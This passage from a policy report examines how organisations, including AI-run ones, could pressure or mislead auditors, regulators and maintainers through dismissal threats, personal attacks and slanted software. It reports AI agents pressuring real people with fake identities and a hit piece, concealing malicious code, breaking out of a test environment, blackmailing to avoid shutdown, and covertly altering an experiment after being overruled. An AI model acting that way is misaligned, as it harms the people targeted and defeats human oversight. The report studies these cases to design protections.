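The management threat could become more serious at an AI-run client. When an auditor tells human managers that a product is selling slowly, somebody normally reads the message and decides what to do. An AI purchasing agent with access to the auditor's tool might act on each alert immediately. If the tool flagged 200 slow-selling products overnight, the agent could cancel all 200 orders by morning, and the auditor would later have to value stock whose level its own software had helped determine. The auditor could reduce this risk by sending such alerts only to the company's directors, who would have to decide for themselves before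 any agent acted.

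## Threats of removal and personal attack

An official whom an organization gets dismissed loses their whole job, whereas an audit firm dropped by a client loses only part of its income. Everyone in a post similar to the official's will also notice the dismissal.

Two kinds of rule protect overseers from threats of removal. For-cause protection limits the reasons for which a superior may dismiss an official. A fixed term lets an official stay until a set date without having to please anyone. A short renewable term protects much less, because an official near the end of it needs the goodwill of whoever decides on reappointment. The head of GAO avoids this problem by serving a single, nonrenewable 15-year term.

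Both rules assume three parties: an overseer, a superior who can dismiss the overseer, and an organization that wants the overseer dismissed but has to persuade the superior to do it. The rules bind the superior, so they apply whether a person or an AI system does the persuading.

#### How much protection is enough?

To include the threat of dismissal in the earlier inequality, let *L* be what the post is worth to the overseer, and *t* the chance that an honest report will cost the overseer that post. Honest reporting then survives when

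*r* + *pF* − *tL* ≥ *kS*

In the earlier case where friendship, worth 10, is the only channel left open, *r* + *pF* is 25. If the post is worth 60, the overseer reports honestly as long as *t* is no higher than 25%.

To get an overseer dismissed, the organization has to persuade the overseer's superior, and the dismissal then has to stand. If a bank has a 50% chance of persuading the superior and nothing limits dismissals, *t* is 50% and the overseer keeps quiet. A for-cause rule that blocks three in four dismissals cuts *t* to 12.5%, which is enough to restore honesty. Imperfect protection can therefore work, but an overseer who sees a colleague dismissed will raise their estimate of *t*.

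### US law after *Slaughter* and *Cook*

On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court removed this protection from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and probably from most other regulators. The case concerned Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress may not limit the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

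The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by issuing binding regulations or suing in federal court. Most agencies that oversee companies do this. The Court did not decide whether the ruling applies to specialized courts such as the Tax Court, or to "inferior officers", who work under the head of an agency.

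The Federal Reserve is the one exception so far. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the Fed's governors, who serve 14-year terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing. A court may also keep the governor in office while a lawsuit over the removal continues. The Court did not fully define "cause", but it set a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

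The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without doing so. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, so the notice rule had little effect on *t*.

#### Where a cause comes from

The attempt to remove Lisa Cook began when the head of another agency, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, alleged in a letter that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. Cook is fighting the removal, and the Supreme Court did not consider whether the allegation was true.

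A for-cause rule gives anyone who wants an official dismissed more reason to search that official's past. An investigator might need weeks to go through one official's mortgage papers, court records and old articles. An AI-run bank could go through those of every official who supervises it and pass what it found to a politician who already disliked them. The right to answer the charges protects an official against a false allegation, but an official facing a true but trivial one has to rely on the threshold for dismissal.

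Congress can also limit presidential control by requiring a minimum number of members, or a supermajority, before a commission can act, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a minimum can make dismissals more damaging. When the president removed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members left to decide cases.

### Overseers on the organization's payroll

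Internal auditors, compliance officers and safety researchers work for the organization they review, so it can fire them without having to convince anyone outside it.

| Overseer | Who can dismiss the overseer? | What the organization needs |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve governor | The president, for cause and after a chance to answer | To persuade the president and find a serious cause |
| FTC commissioner | The president, for any reason | To persuade the president |
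| Outside auditor in the EU | The client, but only on proper grounds | Grounds other than a disagreement about the accounts |
| Chief internal auditor | The company, with the board's approval under professional standards | To persuade its own board |
| Junior internal auditor | The company | A manager's decision |

Some laws protect particular internal posts. EU data protection law, for instance, requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them from dismissing or penalizing that officer for doing the job. But these laws mostly protect one senior person, and the staff who read the files usually have only the protection of ordinary employment law.

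#### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for an outsider to judge such a dismissal. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, because an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides.

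The researchers disagree. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, although talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

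Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the company has not specified what the researchers shared or which policy they broke. METR was the outside overseer, and the researchers were among the people who could tell it what had happened. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI punished them for informing an overseer.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, METR may learn less in future. The researchers fear that the way the company communicated about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. Staff who know that three people lost their jobs over sensitive information, but don't know where the limit was, have good reason to say as little as possible. A written list of what employees may tell an evaluator, agreed before the investigation starts, would reduce this problem whichever side is right.

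### How an AI-run organization could use removal

Human managers at OpenAI decided to dismiss the researchers. An AI-run company could hire lobbyists to get an outside regulator removed, as it might to get a regulator's budget cut. After *Slaughter*, lobbying for removal is easier at most US commissions, because the lobbyists no longer have to suggest a cause for removal.

Internal overseers are more exposed to removal if AI systems also manage the staff. Suppose a manufacturer's AI agents schedule work, grade performance and draft recommendations for dismissal. The internal auditor needs records from the purchasing agents, which send them two weeks late every month, so the auditor's reports are late too. After nine late reports in a year, the personnel agent recommends dismissing the auditor. A human director checks the dates, finds them correct and approves the dismissal.

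In this example, no person or AI system tried to remove the auditor. The purchasing agents gave audit requests a low priority, and the personnel agent applied a rule about deadlines. The people who reviewed the dismissal at Andon Labs' shop had an easier task because the records showed when the worker had arrived. The manufacturer's director would also have to find out why the reports were late, and the answer would be in the purchasing agents' records rather than the personnel file.

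An AI-run company could also sideline an auditor without dismissing anyone. It could withdraw the auditor's access to the accounts, move the auditor to another department or abolish the post to save money. A rule that covers only "removal" would not cover these. The EU's ban on penalizing data protection officers is wider and would probably cover some of them.

The procedure in *Cook* would also be useful inside companies. A board could itself make all decisions about its internal auditors' pay, access and employment. Before deciding, it could tell an auditor the charges and give them a chance to answer. The auditor in the example could then produce the emails requesting the records. This works only if the board includes people who do not rely on the same AI system to understand the case.

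### Pressure on the overseer as a person

Someone who has no power over an overseer's job can still threaten the overseer's reputation or peace of mind. AI agents have already pressured people in this way when those people decide whether to accept software into public projects. In February 2026 one agent publicly attacked such a person, and in July another agent used invented identities.

#### The fake accounts of July 2026

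The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests what advanced AI models can do. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity exercise for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its Mythos 5 model.

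In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It then researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm.

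The exercise was artificial, but the maintainer was a real person who had not agreed to take part. No one had told the agent to deceive people or forbidden it from doing so. UK AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told not to deceive. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means, which may have encouraged the agents to break the rules, but they behaved similarly in runs without that fault.

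UK AISI then replayed the situation in simulation to find out whether the model would stop if it had better information. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person. After they also added an instruction not to attack, it stopped in most samples but continued in three of 25.

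Every model in this comparison except Claude Opus 5.5, six of the seven, often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues think Claude Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it suspected more often that someone was testing its alignment, so the improvement might be smaller outside a test.

Given these results, an overseer who asks an organization's AI system whether it would ever pressure an inspector may learn very little about how the system acts when an inspector is blocking its goal.

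#### The published attack of February 2026

The February case happened outside a test. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison reports that an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent proposed a small performance improvement, which Shambaugh rejected. The agent replied with a link to an article it had published accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

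The article was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting the code. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. The agent's configuration file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right, but nothing about attacking people.

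It is uncertain how independently the agent acted. Shambaugh estimates a 75% probability that it wrote and published the article without instructions or approval, a 20% probability that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% probability that a human was pretending to be an AI. One reason for the first estimate is that the agent worked 59 hours without a long break and produced researched posts faster than a person could. But the operator's account cannot be verified, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

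#### How far a maintainer resembles an overseer

A maintainer checks other people's work on behalf of a project's users, and as with an examiner, someone whose work is rejected has a reason to apply pressure. But a maintainer has no legal powers and can usually turn down a contribution without a hearing or an appeal. Many maintainers are volunteers with no employer to protect them. An examiner has a legal department and colleagues who can take over, but also makes decisions worth far more money to the organization under review.

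Some overseers are just as easy to find. US audit firms must publicly name the partner who led each listed company's audit, a rule meant to make partners more accountable. An AI-run client, like anyone else, could use the name to search for everything the partner has published.

Neither incident shows how often pressure succeeds. A maintainer who gave in would have little reason to publicize it, so unsuccessful attempts are more likely to come to light.

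#### The blackmail experiments

The best-known experiments on threats by AI systems were entirely staged. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that someone was about to shut it down and that this person had a secret. Models often threatened to reveal the secret unless the person called off the shutdown. Because the target had direct authority over the AI system, this scenario is closer to oversight than a dispute about code is.

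In one test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has never done so in the same test. In related experiments, training a model on examples of good behavior in similar situations reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Adding an explanation of the values behind each choice reduced the rate to 3%.

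A perfect score on this test is weaker evidence than it looks. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that the scenarios seemed to be tests, and Anthropic warns in its report on the model, which Willison quotes, that the model's behavior in the tests may not represent what it would do in a real situation. Mythos 5, a later Claude model, did pressure a real maintainer, though it used fake supporters instead of a secret.

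Newer models also resist people in authority in ways that involve no threat. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in another fictional setting, where a project leader overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment and restricted what it could post. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The other 11 models intervened covertly only once between them, though many intervened openly without permission. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produced misconduct, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use.

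#### Would such pressure work on an examiner?

A threat can change a decision only if the overseer knows which decision would end it, and knowing this can help the overseer guess who is behind the threat. If 20 unknown accounts tell a bank examiner to improve a bank's rating, the examiner can guess who benefits. Software maintainers have a harder time guessing, because any user of a project might sincerely want a particular change.

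An organization could intimidate examiners without making any demand, by attacking those who had been strict. Suppose a bank has had ten examiners, and hostile articles appeared about four of the five strict ones and none of the five lenient ones. The next examiner would understand the risk without receiving a message. A human manager could do the same, but would have to find people willing to write the articles and keep quiet about them.

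An examiner might also ask to leave the case, which could benefit the organization as much as a lenient report. The agency could remove that advantage by assigning two examiners whenever one withdrew because of harassment. Sharing the decision among several people would also limit how much a threat to any one of them could affect the result.

### Which rules cover intimidation?

Audit ethics covers intimidation most broadly. Under the international code, an intimidation threat need not be intentional, because what counts is the effect on the accountant. One of the code's examples is a client threatening to reveal that the accountant accepted a large gift, which is close to the blackmail scenario. Another is an accountant who feels pressured to agree with a client because the client has more expertise. Auditors of an AI-run company may feel this pressure constantly, even if its agents are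 polite.

The code requires the accountant to reduce the threat to an acceptable level or, if that proves impossible, withdraw. It does not punish the client, so a client that wanted to get rid of a strict auditor might welcome the withdrawal.

Laws that punish the source of the pressure depend more on finding a person responsible.

| Rule | What it covers | Must a human intend the pressure? |
|---|---|---|
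| International ethics code for accountants | Pressure that deters an accountant from being objective | No |
| SEC rule on improper influence on audits | Coercion or manipulation of the auditor by a company's officers or directors, or by anyone acting under their direction | There must be such a person, but it can be enough that they should have known the accounts might become misleading |
| 18 U.S.C. 1517 | Corruptly obstructing a federal examination of a bank | A company can be guilty, but prosecutors normally have to prove the intent of someone who acted for it |
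| 18 U.S.C. 115 | Threats to assault, kidnap or murder a federal official or a member of the official's family | Yes |
| UK Protection from Harassment Act 1997 | Repeated conduct that amounts to harassment | No, if the person responsible ought to have known that it was harassment |

The SEC rule assumes a human chain of command. If a finance director tells an AI agent to wear the auditor down, the director has broken the rule. If the agent does this on its own because the audit is delaying a loan, the company could argue that the agent was not acting under any officer's direction. The SEC could close this gap by making the company responsible for pressure from its automated systems, regardless of who started it.

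The bank obstruction statute raises the same problem of intent as the bribery statute. A court might treat an agent's recorded reasoning as evidence of what the company intended, but the replays of the UK AISI incident suggest that this evidence would be confusing. Mythos 5 often stated, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated, but acknowledged that the maintainer was real when asked separately about much the same facts, so the defense and the prosecution could each quote statements that supported their case.

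Attacks on a person's reputation are even harder to punish. The law on threats against federal officials covers violence, and the US Constitution protects harsh criticism of officials. An official who sues over a false statement generally has to prove that whoever published it knew it was false or had serious doubts about it. The operator in the matplotlib case claimed not to have read the article. If an agent published a similar article about a bank examiner that was false and damaging, there might be no human who had the required state of mind.

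Enforcing any of these laws also requires finding the source. The matplotlib agent's operator remained anonymous and had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. An agency could make tracing easier by requiring the organizations it oversees to register the accounts their AI agents use to communicate. It could then treat any contact about an examination from an unregistered account as a violation if it could show that the account was connected to one of those organizations. An organization determined to hide could still do so, but it could no longer use the excuse that its agent had acted through an account nobody knew about.

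## Software supplied by the overseen organization

Overseers increasingly use AI tools to read contracts, summarize files and choose which transactions to examine. Sometimes the organization under review makes the tool, runs it or can alter it. The organization can then influence an examiner through the tool, without a job offer, fee or threat.

Uber deceived city officials with ordinary software. In December 2014, it was operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission, and inspectors tried to catch its drivers by hailing cars through the app. Isaac (2017) revealed in *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide* that a program called Greyball identified likely officials, partly by tracking who kept opening the app near government offices, and showed them cars that did not exist. The inspectors had only Uber's app to rely on, and the map on their phones looked normal. The city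 later found that Uber had used Greyball to refuse 29 ride requests from its officers.

There is no public evidence so far that an AI developer, or an organization run by AI, has slanted a tool to mislead an auditor or regulator. The concern is based on what suppliers can do, and on a few incidents in which they did something similar for other reasons.

### What the supplier controls

Whoever runs an AI tool writes the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company removed it, and an xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval. A user who saw only Grok's answers would have struggled to notice that those sources were missing.

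The supplier can also change the model itself. An OpenAI update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had not intended this and withdrew the update within days. If an auditor had tested ChatGPT in March, that test would not have covered the updated model.

Finally, the supplier can withdraw the tool, which reduces what the overseer can do rather than changing what it believes, as a slanted summary might. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but that was Anthropic's choice.

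An invented example shows how hard a slant can be to detect. An AI-run bank gives its examiners an assistant that searches its 1,000 business loans for serious defects. Fifty of the loans are defective, including 20 of the 100 made to property developers. The assistant never flags a sound loan, and at first it catches 90% of the defective ones. Then an update reduces the share of defective developer loans it catches to 30%.

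| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Defective loans the assistant flags | 45 | 33 |
| Defects an examiner finds, on average, by reading 50 random loans it cleared | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Defects an examiner finds, on average, by reading 20 developer loans it cleared | 0.5 | 3.0 |

An examiner who receives 33 well-explained warnings has no obvious reason to suspect that 12 are missing. A random check of the cleared loans would probably not reveal the change, because finding one defect is unremarkable both before and after the update. The check has to concentrate on the loans the bank most wants passed.

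The bank's agents could produce this result without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose the agent that maintains the assistant has a target of reducing examiners' follow-up questions. Warnings about developer loans lead to the most questions, because half-built office blocks are hard to value. If the agent keeps whichever version of the assistant leads to fewer questions, those warnings will gradually disappear. A human software team could make the same mistake, but an agent could test hundreds of versions in a week and give each examiner a different one.

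### Accounting firms that use Claude

The largest accounting firms have adopted AI models from a small number of developers. In May 2026 KPMG announced that it would build Anthropic's Claude into Digital Gateway, the platform its staff use for client work. *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that all 276,000 employees will have access. In the same month PwC (2026) announced that it would train and certify 30,000 of its professionals on Claude and set up a joint center with Anthropic. Deloitte had said in October 2025 that it would offer Claude to about 470,000 people. *PwC + Anthropic* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, describes EY as the only one of the four to choose Microsoft instead.

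These figures count people with access, so they are a poor guide to how much audit work the model does. The client work that KPMG (2026) mentions is in tax and private equity, but an auditor with access to Claude can still ask it to summarize a client's lease.

In most audits Anthropic is only a supplier with no stake in the result, but it has a stake when it is the client. Anthropic applied to list its shares on Nasdaq in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, and a US registration statement must include audited accounts. An auditor who used Claude to search Anthropic's computing contracts for hidden liabilities would be in roughly the same position as the Portland inspectors.

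*OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted its own registration statement confidentially in June. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* include a clean opinion from Deloitte Ireland on the subsidiary's 2024 accounts. So a firm in the Deloitte network audits part of OpenAI, while the network has adopted the model of OpenAI's main competitor. Deloitte Ireland declares its independence in one sentence and does not list the software it used, which is normal for an audit report.

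A competitor's tool is probably safer for an audit than the client's own. If Claude judged OpenAI's accounts too harshly, OpenAI would have good reason to find the error and complain. If a tool were too lenient on its own maker, the maker would not complain, and investors would not know that anything was missing.

Dependence on a supplier also creates an incentive to stay on good terms with it. Lichtenberg quotes a strategy chief at the consultancy Capgemini, who thinks the consulting firms need the AI developers more than the developers will continue to need them. If KPMG had spent three years building its tax business around Claude, an unfavorable change in the contract would be expensive. Staff have a stake too. Anthropic awards its certificates to individuals, who can take them to another employer, and a certificate in Claude is worth more if Claude does well. For most people this interest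 is tiny, but limits on fees would not cover it.

KPMG told Lichtenberg that Anthropic will not train Claude on data from KPMG's clients, and that the data will stay in KPMG's secure environment. This protects the clients' secrets but doesn't affect what Claude leaves out of a summary.

### AI models for a dollar

US agencies began to receive AI models almost free in 2025. That August, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the federal government, announced one-year deals with OpenAI and Anthropic for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI 42 cents for 18 months.

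Some of the agencies that could use these offers oversee the companies that made them. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, xAI, Google's parent company and four other firms to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots as companions. The commission's staff could have used ChatGPT to summarize OpenAI's answers. That is an opportunity for influence, but showing that anyone used ChatGPT this way would require records of what the staff typed.

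Regulators use such models in their reviews. The Food and Drug Administration introduced an assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help staff summarize reports of side effects, review plans for clinical trials and choose which sites to inspect. Press reports said it ran on Claude. The FDA regulates drug companies and has little to do with Anthropic, so a slant in Anthropic's favor would hardly matter. But a drug company that knew how Elsa processed documents could write its application to suit the model. The FDA would also lose capacity if Claude became unavailable.

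In early 2026 President Trump, rather than Anthropic, moved to end federal agencies' use of Claude by ordering every agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. The order has been in litigation since, and even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige an agency to start using Claude again. The $1 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic reached the end of their first year in August 2026, while xAI's runs until March 2027 under its original terms. Agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but only a log kept with each case file could show which version of a model an examiner consulted on a particular day.

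### The court rulings on Anthropic

The order came out of a dispute over military use of Claude. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept restrictions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 27 and March 3 the president and the secretary of war also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it.

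Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that there were two designations under two laws, so the company had to fight in two courts. One law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" sabotages or manipulates a product. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 act on federal purchasing and covers the same risk from "any person". Hickey (2026) notes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under the 2018 act can go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

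In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, a lawyer for Anthropic argued that the government had to consider milder measures first and could stop buying a model it disliked, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon reviewed the designation and upheld it in June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

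On September 25 the court ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

In August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation under the other law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In its order, the court called the record the government produced to justify its actions "slim".

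The appeals court accepted that a supplier's control over a model can be dangerous. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had acted to punish Anthropic for what the company said. The two results can be reconciled, because a government can use a supplier's dangerous ability as a pretext. Neither result requires that Anthropic ever tampered with a model, and the designations are not evidence that it did.

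The majority's reasoning is useful for insulation rules because it treats the ability to influence as enough. Cooling-off periods work the same way. During one, a senior examiner may not join the bank even if the prospect of the job never changed a rating. By that logic, an overseer should not rely on a tool that the organization under review can alter, even if nobody has proved misuse. The objection is that nearly every supplier can alter its software, and a regulator can't write its own operating system. A narrower rule would apply only when the supplier is under review or has a stake in the result.

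The California ruling shows why it matters who applies such a rule. An official who can declare a supplier untrustworthy at will can use that power against suppliers, including those the official is supposed to oversee fairly. A fixed rule that examiners use someone else's tool whenever the bank made the first one leaves much less room for such abuse.

### How far people defer to AI output

A slanted tool does little harm if its users check everything it produces, but experiments suggest that many would not. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton business school gave people short reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower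 when it was wrong. Having the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this deference to the assistant "cognitive surrender".

The setup is close to the situation this section covers, since someone other than the user had secretly altered the tool. But the participants were not auditors and had little to lose by being wrong.

Professionals also defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Because the researchers invented the suggestions, the results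 do not depend on how good AI was in 2023.

Experience therefore reduces the effect, but it remains large. Auditors may do better than radiologists, because they have weeks to consider an account and colleagues who review their work, whereas a radiologist may look at an image for a minute or two. But a radiologist who doubts the suggestion can look at the image again, while an auditor who receives a summary of 4,000 contracts has to open the contracts to find out what it omits.

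KPMG and the University of Texas at Austin analyzed 1.4 million interactions between KPMG's professionals and AI, and a KPMG executive told Lichtenberg that only 5% led to meaningful outcomes. That figure measures how skillfully people used the tools, so it does not mean that staff accepted whatever they received in the other 95%. KPMG now trains staff to think before they prompt and to check the result. This should catch ordinary mistakes, but it is less likely to catch an omission, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

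### What the existing rules examine

US gift rules let individual federal employees accept gifts worth up to $20 at a time, and $50 a year, from a company that their agency regulates. If a license to an AI model normally costs $360 a year, the company could not give one to an examiner. But anything the government obtains under a contract does not count as a gift. The company can therefore sell an agency with 5,000 people licenses for all of them for $1, and the discount of about $1.8 million does not count toward the gift limit.

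Procurement rules cover price, competition and security. A 2025 executive order also addresses what language models write, requiring agencies to buy only models that are truthful and politically neutral, but a politically neutral model could still be less critical of its developer. The most relevant rules are those on organizational conflicts of interest, which restrict contractors whose other interests could bias their advice. For example, a contractor generally may not evaluate its own products for the government. But the drafters had consultants in mind, and an official who orders chatbot licenses may not think of the chatbot as a consultant.

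The SEC forbids an audit firm to have a direct business relationship with an audit client, but exempts a firm that is "a consumer in the ordinary course of business". KPMG's alliance with Anthropic, in which Claude powers a product that KPMG offers its own clients, looks like more than ordinary consumption, so KPMG would have great difficulty auditing Anthropic while the alliance lasted. A firm that only bought 10,000 Claude subscriptions would probably qualify for the exemption, although its auditors might rely on Claude just as much.

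IESBA's *Final Pronouncement* (2023) revised the international ethics code to deal directly with the use of any technology, including future technologies as far as possible. Most of the revision's independence provisions specify when an audit firm may sell technology services to a client. Such services can create a self-review threat.

The code also covers technology that the auditor buys from the client, but treats it only as a purchase. Licensing it does not usually threaten independence if the deal is in the normal course of business and at arm's length. A very large transaction might create a self-interest threat, and the firm should then reduce it. A $20 subscription at the ordinary price easily meets these conditions, even if the auditor uses it to decide which of the client's contracts to read.

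Another part of the code comes closer, requiring an accountant who intends to use the output of technology to decide whether that is appropriate for the purpose. The factors to consider include whether anyone has tested the tool and who oversees its updates. The code's warning about automation bias predates 2023. A careful auditor could conclude from these provisions that a client's own model is the wrong tool for that client's audit, but none of them is explicit about this. IESBA's *Technology* overview now lists AI agents among the developments that create or amplify risks to independence, and the board has a permanent expert group that could take up the question.

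| Rule | What it examines | Does it cover a slanted tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal gift limits | What one employee receives | No, if the agency has a contract |
| Rules on contractors' conflicts of interest | Whether a contractor's interests could bias its advice | Possibly, if the agency treats the tool as advice |
| Supply-chain law (41 U.S.C. 4713) | Whether someone could manipulate the product | Yes, but an official has to invoke it |
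| SEC rule on business relationships | Whether auditor and client are in business together | An alliance, but not an ordinary purchase |
| International code on buying from a client | Price, terms and size of the purchase | No |
| International code on using technology | Whether the tool suits the purpose | Partly, if the auditor considers who controls it |

All of these rules apply in the same way whether AI or people run the supplier. In both cases, the gift and purchase rules fail to catch a slanted tool, because they measure the value that passes to the overseer and a slanted tool may have an ordinary price.

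### Several suppliers or a fixed copy

KPMG's executives say the alliance with Anthropic is not exclusive and that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini will stay in use. Having several suppliers is a good defense if the overseer runs the same files through more than one tool. In the earlier example, the bank's assistant missed 14 defective developer loans after the update. A second tool from an unrelated company, with a 90% success rate and no tendency to miss the same loans, would find 12 or 13 of them. It would also expose the pattern, because about 70% of the disagreements between the two tools would concern property developers, who have only a tenth of the loans.

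Having several tools available gives no such protection if each file passes through only one of them, as when staff use Claude for tax, Copilot for email and Gemini for research. Two products may also contain the same model. Microsoft has offered Claude inside Copilot since September 2025, so an auditor who compares Claude's answer with Copilot's could be comparing two answers from Claude.

An overseer can also run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a developer cannot change or withdraw a copy once it is downloaded. Tests of the copy stay valid because it does not change. This protects well against influence through updates and withdrawal, and a public regulator with a modest budget could probably afford it for document work. A contract that fixes one version of a model on the supplier's computers gives weaker protection,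 because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

A fixed copy keeps any slant the model had when it was downloaded. To look for slant, the overseer could plant defects in old files, with extra cases where the supplier has something at stake, and see which ones the model misses. The copy will also become outdated as the organization under review improves its own systems, so the overseer has to replace it at some point. The overseer could do this between examinations and run last year's files through both versions before relying on the new one.

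## Persuasion, selective evidence and volume

Examiners with trustworthy software still depend on the bank for most of the material they examine. The bank answers their questions, keeps the records and decides how many documents to send. It can win a lenient report without making an offer or a threat, by arguing well, choosing what evidence exists or sending more than anyone can read.

### How persuasive conversational AI is

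*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this so far. In them, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them to adopt a set position. The conversations averaged nine minutes and typically moved opinions about nine points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

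The models persuaded people mainly by supplying facts. Models instructed to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could, and each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. Extra training also increased persuasion. A second model, built to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade most, was used to pick the replies of a small, freely available model. That raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, level with one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. An organization could therefore run a very persuasive system without a leading developer's help or permission.

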